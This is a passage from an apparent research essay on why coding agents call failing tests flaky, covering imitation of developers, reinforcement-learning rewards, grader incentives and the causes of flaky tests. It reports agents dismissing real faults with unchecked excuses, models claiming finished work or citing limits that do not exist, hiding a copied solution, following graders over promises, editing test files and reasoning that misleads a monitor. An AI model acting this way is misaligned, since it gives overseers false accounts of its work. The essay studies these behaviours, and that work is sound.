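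The model can learn from this record that "known flake" follows the timeout 70% of the time, but it cannot distinguish the 70 flakes from the 30 real faults. If it always writes the most likely continuation, it will call all 100 timeouts flaky, including the 30 real faults. If it chooses "known flake" at random 70% of the time, it will dismiss about 21 of the 30 real faults and fail to recognise about 21 of the 70 flakes. The developers in this example made no mistakes, but the model does because their decisions depended on information missing from its training text.

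Developers sometimes wrongly call a failure flaky, and the comment stays in the record. The correction may appear weeks later in a different discussion, so a model could learn the wrong diagnosis without ever connecting it to the correction.

The last requirement is that the habit survives the rest of the model's training. A coding agent can rerun the test as well as continue text, and its developers train it further on how to do its job. This training could remove the habit, for example by including many cases in which somebody checks a failure properly.

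Training could also reinforce the habit. One way to train a new agent is to have it imitate transcripts of an older agent's successful jobs. If "successful" means that the hidden tests passed, those transcripts will contain many unchecked dismissals. FeatureArc gives a rough idea of how many. At least 120 of its dismissals came from stages in which the new feature worked, and only 23 dismissals in the whole benchmark followed a baseline run. At least 97 dismissals without a baseline run (though perhaps with a rerun) would therefore get through a filter that looked only at the new feature, and the new agent would be trained to imitate them.

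### Models that copy flaky code

Some evidence that models reproduce this kind of fault comes from test writing. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large existing test files from four database systems and asked them to extend the files to cover more corner cases. They then ran the new tests 30 times to see which were flaky.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made existing tests flaky by adding a line to each that made it fail at random half the time. They then showed the files to the models. The models copied the line into about two-thirds of the tests they wrote for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and about half of those they wrote for MySQL, an open-source one. The line checks nothing about the database, so a programmer who understood it would see that it was useless.

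The models also repeated a mistake that nobody had planted. One SAP HANA test file had a function that increased a counter and did not reset it afterwards, which already made existing tests flaky. Both models used the function in their new tests without resetting the counter, producing nine flaky tests between them.

Copying from the file does not explain every flaky test. Berndt and colleagues found no flaky tests among the existing ones for the databases DuckDB and SQLite, but the models wrote nearly 100 flaky ones. Most of these relied on the database returning results in an order that was not guaranteed. The models may have learned in training to assume a fixed order, or they may not have known how the databases behave, so a mistake that looks human is not necessarily imitation.

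The planted line supports the imitation hypothesis only partly. It shows that models will repeat a bad pattern that a careful reader would reject. But the pattern was in the prompt when the model wrote the test, whereas the hypothesis is about text the model saw months earlier in training. The model was also extending an existing code file, which gave it a reason to follow the file's style, and that is a different task from deciding whether a failure is real. The two models are also old, and a current model might notice that the line was useless.

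The experiment is more relevant to a second way agents could acquire the habit, which is by reading the repository they are working on. That repository may contain skip markers, comments such as "flaky, ignore", and many commits called "retry CI". An agent could copy a verdict from these, as GPT-4o copied the coin toss, regardless of its training. Berndt and colleagues suspect that the models relied more heavily on the file for SAP HANA because its source code had not been in their training data. If so, agents working on a company's private code might be especially quick to adopt its developers' attitude to failing tests.

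The remedy depends on why the agent calls failing tests flaky. If it is relying on comments in the repository, a team can clean up those comments or tell the agent to disregard them. If it learned the habit in training, it will call failing tests flaky even in a repository that has no flaky tests.

### An experiment on the training text

The repository route would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take a project with a failing test, make one copy with comments and commits that call its tests flaky and one without, and compare how often the same agent dismisses the failure in each copy.

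To test whether training data pass on the habit, researchers could train identical models on three versions of a large collection of public code discussions. The first would keep developers' bare verdicts, such as "known flake, rerunning". The second would replace each verdict with a neutral comment of the same length. The third would add the evidence for each verdict, as in "known flake: also fails on the old code, 3 times in 10". Researchers would repeat each training run with different random starting points, because two models trained on the same text can still behave differently.

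Every model would then face the same failures. The researchers would need to know the true cause of each one, and the set should include regressions and flaky failures with similar error messages, so that a model could not tell them apart by the message alone. Each model could rerun a test or try it on the old code before deciding. To detect a difference between dismissing 80% of failures and dismissing 90%, the researchers would need roughly 200 failures per model, given the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

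If the hypothesis is right, models trained on bare verdicts should dismiss more failures without checking than those trained on neutral comments, and models trained on verdicts with evidence should run more checks. The researchers would have to score regressions and flaky failures separately. A model trained on no text about flaky tests might dismiss fewer of both simply because it hadn't learned that flaky tests exist. It would be clearer evidence of a bad habit if models trained on bare verdicts dismissed more regressions but correctly identified no more flaky failures.

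A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. If the researchers started with a model already trained on most of the public internet, it would have learned the phrase "known flake" before the experiment, and further training on neutral text might not erase it. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem but is expensive. A small model trained that way might be too weak to work as an agent, in which case the researchers could show it a test failure and ask what a developer should do next.

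They should also measure the models before and after any reinforcement learning. If the groups already differ before it, the training text is the cause. If they start out alike and all begin to dismiss failures once training rewards them for finishing jobs, the reward is the more likely cause.

### Agents that believe every failure

A rival view is that agents don't have this habit. On this view, they lack the experience that makes developers cynical about tests, so they take every failure at face value and try to get rid of it. Some cases fit this view.

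*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. After the agent's patch, only one test was still failing. The agent reran the database migration test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing its patch again, until it ran out of steps and failed the task. A developer with the OpenStack habit would have typed "recheck" once or twice and then either investigated or given up. The agent never dismissed the failure as flaky, but it kept rerunning tests after the first few identical results, when another run could add little information.

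In another case from the same work, an agent tried eight times to run a test with a command that could not find it. It could have blamed the environment and stopped, but it found the project's own test program, ran the test properly, and saw all 31 tests pass.

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex CLI updated the tests for jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, after 12 lines of the library's code changed. Codex ran the full set of tests, used the failures as a list of what to repair, and stopped when every test passed and the tests exercised enough of the code. This method could not find outdated tests that still passed. The problem was that Codex relied too much on passing results, and it showed no sign of explaining away failures.

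*Confident and Wrong* (2026) offers weaker support. In a test much like FixedBench, four models all edited already-correct code in most of their 50 runs. This shows agents looking for something to repair, but not how they respond to a failing test.

These cases show that agents don't always dismiss failures when they could. But the jsoup and Django examples are single runs chosen to illustrate particular kinds of behaviour, so they can't overturn the much larger count by Wang and colleagues, in which agents dismissed most of their final red results.

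The agents may have responded differently because their tasks differed. In the jsoup task, the agent's job was to fix the failing tests, so calling them unrelated would have meant refusing to do it. In FeatureArc, the agent's job was to build a feature, and a failure could come from an old test that had little to do with that feature. A model may have learned both responses from developers, who also fix the tests they were asked to fix and use "recheck" when something elsewhere breaks.

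Researchers could test the imitation hypothesis without training new models. If agents copy developers, they should be quicker to dismiss the kinds of failures that developers suspect of being flaky. For example, they should dismiss an integration test more readily than a small test of a single function, and a timeout more readily than a wrong checkout total, even when both failures block the task equally. If agents instead dismiss whatever blocks the task, with little regard to the type of failure, the cause is more likely to be what their training rewarded.

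## How reinforcement learning can reward an unchecked excuse

Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to dismiss failing tests even if no developer had ever done so. It makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so whether the agent learns this habit depends on what the grader scores, how much work it takes the agent to check a failure, and how often a failing test is related to the score.

### One training episode

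Suppose a company trains an agent on the gift-card task. The agent edits the payment module, runs the visible tests (the ones stored in the repository), sees the checkout test time out and writes its closing message. A program then runs the hidden tests on the agent's patch (its edits to the code) and calculates a reward.

In *SWE-World* (2026), where a language model simulates the test run, the reward is 1 only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, also reward an attempt with 1 or 0, depending on whether the final patch passes the hidden tests. They describe how a common training method uses that number:

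*A* = *R* − *M*

Here *R* is the reward for one attempt, and *M* is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The difference, *A* = *R* − *M*, applies to the whole attempt, so training makes every action in it more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

Suppose the agent tries the gift-card task eight times and six patches pass. The average reward is 0.75, so each passing attempt gets +0.25 and each failing one gets −0.75. Two of the passing attempts contain the same patch. In one, the agent ran the checkout test on the old code, saw the same timeout and reported a pre-existing failure. In the other, it blamed "a flaky network issue" without checking. Both get +0.25, so training makes both checking the old code and giving an unchecked excuse slightly more likely.

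This reward does not depend on the agent's report, so it does not in itself favour a false one. If checking used no resources and never changed the patch, training would, on average, neither encourage nor discourage it. The agent would keep whatever habit it already had, including one copied from developers.

But checking can reduce an agent's reward. Agents in Li and colleagues' training could take at most 50 actions per attempt, and a baseline run can use several, because the agent has to set its edits aside, run the test and put the edits back. An agent close to the limit might run out of actions before it finishes. Some companies may also deduct reward for long attempts. Checking can also lead the agent to change correct code, as agents often did in FixedBench, and break a patch that would have passed. When the hidden tests don't cover what a check might find, the agent takes these risks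 without earning any more reward.

Giving each action its own credit would not solve this. Li and colleagues return to up to four points in an attempt, make the agent do something different there, let it continue to the end, and compare the two final rewards. A fairly small model trained this way solved 41.7% of the bug reports in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for the ordinary method given the same training time. But the comparison still relies on the hidden tests, so a baseline run earns credit only when it leads to a better patch, and earns none if the shop's patch would have passed without it. The method also never picks the final submission as a point to compare, so an accurate closing message earns nothing extra.

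### Failing tests that cannot affect the score

Most training tasks come from repairs that developers have already made to real projects. The task builder runs the project's tests on the code before and after the repair, and uses the results to fill the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. A test that fails both times goes on neither list. The agent can run that test and see it fail, but the failure doesn't affect the reward.

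Companies and researchers now build these tasks in large numbers. Pan, Wang and colleagues collected 2,438 tasks from Python projects for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, all built on fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

Builders of coding tasks try to keep flaky tests out of the scoring. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran each project's full set of tests before and after the repair. They repeated this three times and dropped any task whose results changed between repeats, which removed 970 of 33,049 tasks (2.9%). Li and colleagues applied their own three-run filter to the SWE-Gym tasks and kept 2,272 of 2,438, removing 6.8%.

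These filters target inconsistent results, so they don't catch a test that fails every time. For example, if a test needs the internet and the training container is offline, the task passes the filter, and every agent that attempts it can see a failing test that doesn't affect its score.

SWE-rebench V2 tried to avoid such failures by having an agent set up each project until its tests ran without missing software or similar problems. But the agent did this only once per project, on a recent version of the code, and the setup was reused for tasks from older versions, where some tests may not have worked. The published totals count the tasks and projects that each filter removed, but not the tests that were already failing when an agent started a task. Readers would need that count to judge how often training presents agents with failures that don't matter.

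The first version of the dataset left more tests out of the scoring. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) validated more than 21,000 tasks using only the tests that developers had added or changed along with the repair. If a trainer scores agents on the same tests, an agent could break a feature that some other test covers, dismiss that test's failure as unrelated, and still get full marks. Badertdinov and colleagues worried about the opposite error, in which a flawed test penalises a correct solution. They trained a model to predict which tests were sound, and its predictions matched human reviewers' judgements 67% of the time.

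In some other environments, such as those in *SWE-smith* (2025), an agent that dismissed test failures would fail nearly every task. *SWE-smith* puts bugs into working code, and the agent's task is to make the failing tests pass. It creates no hidden tests, and the agent can run the fail-to-pass tests in the repository. Its bugs also break a much larger share of a project's existing tests than bugs from real reports do. What an agent learns about failing tests from reinforcement learning therefore depends on the mix of environments a company uses.

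### What the filters miss

Three runs are too few to find a test that rarely fails. A test that fails at random in one run out of twenty will pass three runs in a row about 86% of the time and stay in the scoring set. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) ran the tests several times on the reference solution and dropped any task with inconsistent results. Dan and colleagues still found tasks in that benchmark where one unrelated or flaky failure could cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. *R2E-Gym* (2025) generates some of its tests automatically, which may add instability, because Berndt and colleagues found that models sometimes write flaky tests.

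Running the reference solution more times would not reveal every flaky test, because a test can be stable on that solution and flaky on the agent's. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Two of the tasks involved Python sets, which don't keep their items in a fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items and passed every time, but some of the models' solutions left them unsorted and passed only when the order happened to be right.

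If an agent's change made a test fail intermittently, the agent could truthfully call the test flaky, but not unrelated to its change. If the test then happened to pass during grading, the agent would be rewarded, and training would reinforce both the bug and the excuse.

### A hundred failing tests

A made-up example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an agent sees 100 test failures during training, and 90 of them never affect its reward. An agent that dismisses all 100 then loses reward in at most 10 cases. It loses reward in fewer cases if it couldn't have fixed some of the faults anyway, or if the patch would have failed for another reason. If 15 of the 90 failures come from real faults that the hidden tests don't cover, the agent loses no reward for dismissing those faults.

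| Visible failures | Cause | Is "unrelated to my change" true? | Effect of dismissing on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Old faults, missing network access, chance | Yes | None |
| 15 | The agent's change, in code that the hidden tests don't cover | No | None |
| 10 | The agent's change, in code that the hidden tests cover | No | Loses the reward if the agent could have repaired the fault |

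The agent makes 25 false dismissals, and at most 10 of them cost it anything.

Whether checking would pay depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of failures that come from a fault the hidden tests cover, *r* the chance that a check leads the agent to repair such a fault, and *c* the average reward that a check costs. Checking every failure raises the expected reward if

*p* × *r* > *c*.

In the example *p* is 0.1. If *r* is 0.5, checking raises the expected reward as long as each check loses less than 0.05 of a reward. Checking all 100 failures gains about 5 rewards. If each check loses 0.02, the total loss is 2, so training should encourage checking. If each check loses 0.08, the total loss is 8, so training should encourage dismissal. A reward based on hidden tests can therefore encourage either checking or dismissal, and a small penalty for long attempts could change which one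 it encourages.

An agent could do better than either policy by checking only the failures that look connected to its edit. Training would probably favour this if the error messages gave good clues about whether the edit caused a failure. The agent would still dismiss most failures without checking them, and most of those dismissals would be correct.

The agent can go wrong when it moves to a project where the odds are different. Suppose every test at the shop was passing an hour ago. Nearly any new failure then comes from the agent's change or from chance, not from an old fault. An agent that learned its habits from repositories full of old failures could still dismiss the timeout.

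Nobody has published *p* for a real training run, but FeatureArc provides rough evidence. Its agents that ended a stage on a failing test did only slightly worse on the hidden tests than those that ended on a passing one. If training environments are similar, a failing test only weakly predicts that an agent will lose its reward, so agents have little reason to learn to investigate.

### Graders that read the report

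A company can also have a language model grade an agent's work. *SWE-RM* (2025) adds a model's score to the reinforcement learning of coding agents, partly because test results are noisy and give little information about why an attempt failed. A grader that reads the whole trajectory could detect that the agent never reran the test, but one that reads only the report might score "a flaky network issue unrelated to this change" higher than "the checkout test timed out and I don't know why", because the first sounds more finished. Training would then reward the excuse directly, regardless of how many failures affect the hidden tests.

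Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives evidence that a model can adapt how it presents its work to a grader. In coding environments, the researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. They applied it at 50 random points in each attempt, and another model judged whether the descriptions referred to grading. Because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, they compared its results with a simpler measure of the same activity, and the two broadly agreed.

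The descriptions referred to grading more often as training went on, mostly in environments where Anthropic thought a model could exploit a language-model grader. They usually noted only that a grader existed, but some concerned how it would interpret an action. The model's written reasoning rarely mentioned the grader.

The researchers then weakened the internal activity associated with being graded. Three of the model's habits became less common: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring it had followed the user's instructions. The model's reward for behaviour in those environments also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic says the change affected the presentation of the solutions more than their content, though it did not measure the content.

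Graders seem to have encouraged agents to flag judgement calls, which looks like candour. This affects how an agent words a dismissal more than whether it checks. Graders could just as easily teach an agent to write "this may be flaky" with no more checking than it would do before writing "this is flaky".

Awareness of the grader also explains only part of the habits. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but references to grading fell only modestly. All these experiments used a version of the model that differs from the released Mythos 5.

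Two cases in the card come closer to rationalisation. In one, the history of a repository contained the finished solution to the agent's task. The agent copied from it and, in its reasoning, justified a choice partly by saying that the name was "reasonably concise". It did not mention the solution in its report to the user. The tool's descriptions at that point referred to making the choice look like good engineering. In the other case, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers. The model made one search, declared that nothing was relevant and stopped. The tool's descriptions referred to running out of tokens (the units of text a model processes), although 2.43 million remained.

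Neither agent was explaining a failing test, and Anthropic warns against treating the descriptions as a reliable record of a model's thoughts. But the second case shows how a model could stop for one reason and give the user another. The shop's agent could likewise have written "flaky" because it was about to end its turn.

### Seeking apparent success, or a reflex

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a broader explanation in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, where the models often skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they might call it future work or a documented limitation, or cite a time limit that did not exist. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done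 well, possibly at the expense of doing well. Greenblatt suspects it comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model could get a higher reward by skipping a part it might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission.

The explanation only partly fits failing tests. Greenblatt saw the least trouble on ordinary programming tasks with results that a program can check, such as a failing test. The reason for the failure is harder to grade. A program can detect at once that the checkout test timed out, but it needs more runs to determine whether the network caused the timeout. An agent that says "flaky" is therefore replacing an easily verified bad result with a claim that is harder to check.

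Greenblatt's evidence is one researcher's experience with agents that worked unsupervised for unusually long periods. It can't show how common the behaviour is or how much of it is due to training.

A rival explanation is that such excuses are reflexes. On this view, phrases like "flaky and unrelated" coincided with high scores in training, so the model now produces them whenever a job reaches a similar point, without aiming to look successful or working out what a grader would reward. A model that did pursue reward would change its behaviour when it learned that the grader rewards something else.

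Greenblatt's observations give some support to both sides. The models kept making excuses after instructions meant to prevent them, as expected of a reflex. But they responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to an objection from an AI reviewer, so the behaviour also depended on the audience. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Greenblatt thinks that much, perhaps most, of the behaviour comes less from a single idea of success than from a jumble of motivations that did well in training.

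They make different predictions about what happens when the incentive goes away.

| Change | If dismissals are a reflex | If the agent pursues apparent success or reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that its grader penalises unchecked dismissals | Little change | More checks, especially ones the grader can see |
| The agent learns that nobody will grade the job | Little change | The behaviour changes, but the direction is hard to predict |
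| Training continues with a reward for checking | Fewer unchecked dismissals in cases like those in training, with uncertain effects elsewhere | Fewer unchecked dismissals wherever the agent expects a similar grader |

The test in the first row is the easiest to run, since it only requires changing the instructions. The third row matters most to a company that wants to fix the problem. A reflex might need retraining across many kinds of failure, while an agent that pursues reward might learn quickly but stop checking once it believes it is no longer being graded. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if a company removed every bad incentive from its current training environments.

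### Does training make models follow the grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which did not include safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

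The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though they could finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

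The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. If it had been acting purely on reflex, the rates in both columns would have been similar. The grader's influence also grew during training across 14 coding evaluations where the documents concerned harmless coding style choices, while the balance between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a reward based only on unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Before that training, gpt-oss-120b's beliefs about the grader shifted a coding-style choice by 33 percentage points, and afterward they shifted it by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. Therefore, rewarding test results alone can strengthen a model's general tendency to follow the grader.

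The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on some evaluations. Later versions may also have learned the invented documents better, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and did not think it explained the result. They also point out that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without a general tendency to follow its grader. Dismissing failures as flaky could be such a trick, even in a model that follows its grader elsewhere.

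### Reasoning that defends a trained habit

An agent's instructions can also conflict with its training. Suppose the shop's owners write "investigate every failure before you call it flaky", but the agent has learned in training to finish quickly. It might disobey, or it might find a reason why the instruction doesn't apply.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) created conflicts like this with a small model, Llama 3 8B. They used reinforcement learning to instil a preference, such as choosing a delayed payoff over an immediate one or complying with harmful requests, and then gave the model written principles that called for the opposite. None of the five pairings involved programming.

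As training went on, the models followed the principles less and defended their choices more. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which the model works towards a desired answer by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its score was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled answers.

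The reasoning also misled a monitor, a second copy of Llama 3 8B that checked whether each answer followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly rejected an answer when shown it alone but approved it when also shown the reasoning. The larger model made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. An agent could similarly persuade a weak grader that the network must have caused a timeout, and the grader would then reward the agent for that explanation.

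The experiment probably exaggerates how readily models reason this way. In four of the five pairings, the prompt had the model give its preferred answer before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

### An experiment on flakiness itself

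These studies show that reinforcement learning can change how a model presents its work, how closely it follows a grader, and how it defends a choice. None of them isolates claims that a test is flaky, so they don't establish whether reinforcement learning makes agents dismiss failing tests. Researchers could find out by varying how often those failures matter.

Researchers could test whether the reward shapes the habit of dismissing failures without checking them. They would train two copies of the same model on the same programming tasks, with a reward based only on hidden tests. In one copy's environments, 90% of the visible failures would have no effect on the reward, compared with 10% in the other's. Both agents would then work on new projects containing failures with known causes. If the reward shapes the habit, the first agent should dismiss more real faults and make fewer baseline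 runs. A penalty for long attempts should widen the gap, because checking makes an attempt longer. If both agents dismiss failures as often as the original model did, the habit probably came from earlier training, and making the reward depend on old failures would do little to remove it.

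## What makes tests flaky, and the traces each cause leaves

An agent may be right that a failing test is flaky, whatever led it to say so. The claim is easier to check if the agent also names a cause, because each cause makes a test fail under particular conditions, which someone can often create on purpose. Researchers have compiled lists of causes to help developers repair flaky tests, and the same lists can help people check an agent's claim.

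### Fourteen causes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues compiled the list of causes that most later studies start from. They searched the commit messages of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, for "intermit" and "flak". They then examined 201 commits that seemed to fix a flaky test, from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161.

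The most common cause, with 74 commits, was asynchronous waiting, in which a test starts something slow and uses the result before it is ready. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online. The test failed whenever the server took longer. The developers fixed it by making the test wait until the server responded.

Concurrency accounted for 32 commits. Hive, a data-analysis system, had a bug in its own code that let one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) change a set of settings while another thread was reading it. This occasionally made several tests fail.

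Another 19 commits dealt with test order. Several tests for Hadoop, a data-storage system, read a file that a different test was supposed to write first, but nothing guaranteed that order.

The other seven causes were resource leaks (failing to release memory, files or connections), the network, the system clock, file reads and writes, random numbers, rounding in decimal arithmetic, and collections with no fixed order.

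The Mozilla developers surveyed by Eck and colleagues added four causes. They assigned 40 of their 200 tests to the most common of these, a range of accepted results too narrow to include every valid result. They also listed single tests that outgrow their time limit (18), whole suites that do so (4), and tests that fail only on certain platforms (10). A platform failure can look random if the CI service assigns a different type of machine to each run.

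Even when a test is correctly diagnosed as flaky, the cause can be a bug in the code under test. In 38 of the 161 Apache commits, developers changed that code as well as the test, and Luo and colleagues judged that 94% of those changes fixed a real bug.

### Why the counts disagree

Later studies found very different proportions of each cause. Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, searched commit messages in 40 popular projects and classified 358 commits. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, instead ran the tests of 22,352 projects, 200 times in the same order and 200 times in random order. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 passed in some runs and failed in others.

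| Study | How it found flaky tests | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, mostly Java | Commit messages | Asynchronous waiting 46%, concurrency 20%, test order 12% |
| Eck and colleagues, Mozilla | Bug reports marked as fixed | Concurrency 26%, asynchronous waiting 22%, too narrow a range 17% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, JavaScript | Commit messages | Concurrency 21%, asynchronous waiting 20%, operating system 18% |
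| Gruber and colleagues, Python | 400 runs of every test | Test order 59%, infrastructure 28%, everything else 13% |

Part of the difference comes from the programming languages, but the methods also count different tests. A study of fixes counts the flaky tests that developers noticed, understood and repaired, while a study that reruns tests counts those whose results vary under the researchers' conditions. Shuffling the tests exposes dependencies between them that might never cause trouble in a project that always runs its tests in the same order. Repeated runs on well-equipped machines probably miss some tests that fail only when a server is overloaded.

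The infrastructure figure depends especially on the set-up. Gruber and colleagues divided the same-order runs into ten batches of 20, with each batch on a single machine. If a test's result never changed within a batch but differed between batches, they attributed the flakiness to infrastructure. In one example, the Python package installer had failed to install some packages, so the tests could not find the code they needed. A repeat of the study, *FlaPy* (2023), attributed only 39 of 2,460 flaky tests (1.6%) to infrastructure and 1,878 to test order, which was again the leading cause.

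The ranking of causes also depends on which projects are studied. Of the 735 commits that Hashemi and colleagues' search first returned, 467 came from Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on many kinds of machine, which may explain why operating systems rank so high. *A Large Language Model Approach to Classify Flakiness in C++ Projects* (Sun, Ståhl and Sandahl, 2025) covers 55 flaky tests. The most common cause was the system clock, which accounted for 18 of them. The paper leaves out tests that developers fixed by changing the production code.

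An agent therefore can't assume the likely cause of a flaky test without considering the project. Gruber and colleagues examined 100 of the Python tests whose results varied even in a fixed order, and attributed 42 to the network, 37 to randomness and only 3 to asynchronous waiting, which was the most common cause in the Apache projects.

### An experiment for each cause

The next table lists the main causes of flaky tests, the evidence each tends to leave, and an easy way to expose the cause. Most of the examples of evidence come from these studies.

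| Cause | How it makes a test flaky | What it leaves in the log or code | Cheapest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | The test checks a result before it is ready | A fixed pause, followed by a check that finds nothing there yet | Shorten the pause, or delay the operation the test is waiting for |
| Concurrency | Threads use the same data in an unlucky order | An error about simultaneous changes, or a program that hangs | Add processor load, or run many copies at once |
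| Test order | Another test changes shared data or fails to prepare it | A missing or leftover file, record or setting | Run the test alone, then shuffle the suite |
| Resource leak | The program does not release files, memory or connections | "Too many open files", or no free connections | Lower the limit, or repeat the test without restarting the program |
| Network or outside service | A connection or a remote server fails | "Connection refused", "read timed out" or "service unavailable" | Cut the network and compare the error messages |
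| System clock | The result depends on the date, time or time zone | A call for the current time, or two times a millisecond apart | Freeze the clock at the moment of the failure |
| Randomness | The test does not allow for every possible value | Random values with no fixed seed (the number that determines the sequence) | Fix the seed, then try several others |
| Unordered collection | The test expects items in a fixed order | The right items in the wrong order | Sort both lists before comparing them |
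| Too narrow a limit | The test rejects a valid result or a slightly slow run | A near miss, such as 201.15 milliseconds against a limit of 200 | Widen the limit and record the actual value |
| Machine or platform | The test needs something that only some machines provide | A missing package, a full disk or a permission error | Run the test on a fresh machine |

Some of these experiments take little work. Luo and colleagues judged that 63 of the 74 asynchronous-waiting failures could each be triggered by adding a single delay to the code, although finding the right place for it could be difficult. Randomness can be just as easy to expose. Gruber and colleagues describe a test that shuffled a deck of cards and required the top card to change. Occasionally the shuffle left the same card on top, and the test failed. With a fixed seed, the shuffle is the same on every run, so the test either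 always passes or always fails.

An experiment may show that a condition can cause a failure without showing that it caused this one. Suppose the online shop's agent cuts the network and the checkout test times out with the same message as before. This shows that a network fault can produce the message, but a bug in the gift-card code could produce it too. The agent would learn more by raising the time limit from 30 seconds to two minutes. If the order number arrives after 35 seconds, the checkout is slow, and the agent still has to find out whether its own code slowed it down. If the order number still hasn't arrived after two minutes, a slightly slow server is probably not the cause.

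### Why a named cause is easier to check

Calling a test flaky implies only that it will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. A pass on the next run fits that claim, and so do ten failures in a row, because the test may fail most of the time, like the token-swap test that failed in 44 of 47 runs. Saying that a test depends on test order is more specific, because it implies that the result will change when the other tests run in a different order or don't run at all. The shop's checkout test takes about 30 seconds to time out, so the agent could check this in about a minute by running the test alone and then together with the test that usually precedes it.

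The result also distinguishes two kinds of order dependence. A test is a "victim" if it passes alone but fails after another test has changed something they share, and "brittle" if it fails alone because it needs another test to prepare something first. Of the 3,906 order-dependent tests that Gruber and colleagues could classify this way, 3,168 were victims and 738 (about one in five) were brittle. An agent that runs a brittle test alone can mistake the failure for a regression, because the test fails every time even though it would pass in the full suite.

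An agent's change can cause a failure that depends on test order. Luo and colleagues found 23 tests that became flaky some time after developers wrote them, and one of the two main reasons was that a new test interfered with an old one. Suppose the shop's agent writes a gift-card test that leaves a card in a shared basket. The old checkout test now fails when it runs after the new test but passes when it runs alone.

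These experiments are little help with a failure that is repeatable but unrelated to the agent's change, such as one caused by a colleague's broken page. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) treats unrelated failures as a separate problem from flaky ones, because the unrelated ones are genuine and do not come and go at random. An agent that writes "flaky and unrelated" may therefore be making two claims that need different checks.

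### When the log is not enough

The cause of a flaky test often can't be identified from the code and the log. Gültekin and colleagues searched CI logs and found 86 flaky browser tests, which operate a web application through its pages as a user would. One researcher read each test along with logs from a failing and a passing run, and could name a cause for only 36 (42%).

| Cause | Tests |
|---|---|
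| Network or outside service | 23 |
| Environment or configuration | 7 |
| Leftover data or unreleased resources | 5 |
| Asynchronous waiting | 1 |
| Unknown | 50 |

The researcher chose "unknown" whenever naming a cause would have meant guessing, so someone who knew the projects might have identified more causes. Two projects accounted for 15 of the 23 network cases, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

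Even people who repair flaky tests can have trouble finding the cause. In 24 of the 248 Mozilla cases that Eck and colleagues collected, the developers rewrote the test and the code it tested without learning the cause. Luo and colleagues could not understand 27 of the 201 commits they studied, despite spending several hours on each of the 27.

The shop's agent had less evidence than the researcher who read the browser logs, because it had seen one failure and no successful run to compare it with. A dismissal can still be correct when the cause is unknown, since all 50 of the unexplained browser tests were flaky. An agent in this position could report that it doesn't know the cause, or treat the network as a hypothesis and test it.

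Gültekin and colleagues suggest, as future work, building agents that guess a cause from the failing run, then slow the network, use up memory, shift the clock or reorder the tests to see which change affects the result. They have not tried this.

### Several failures at once

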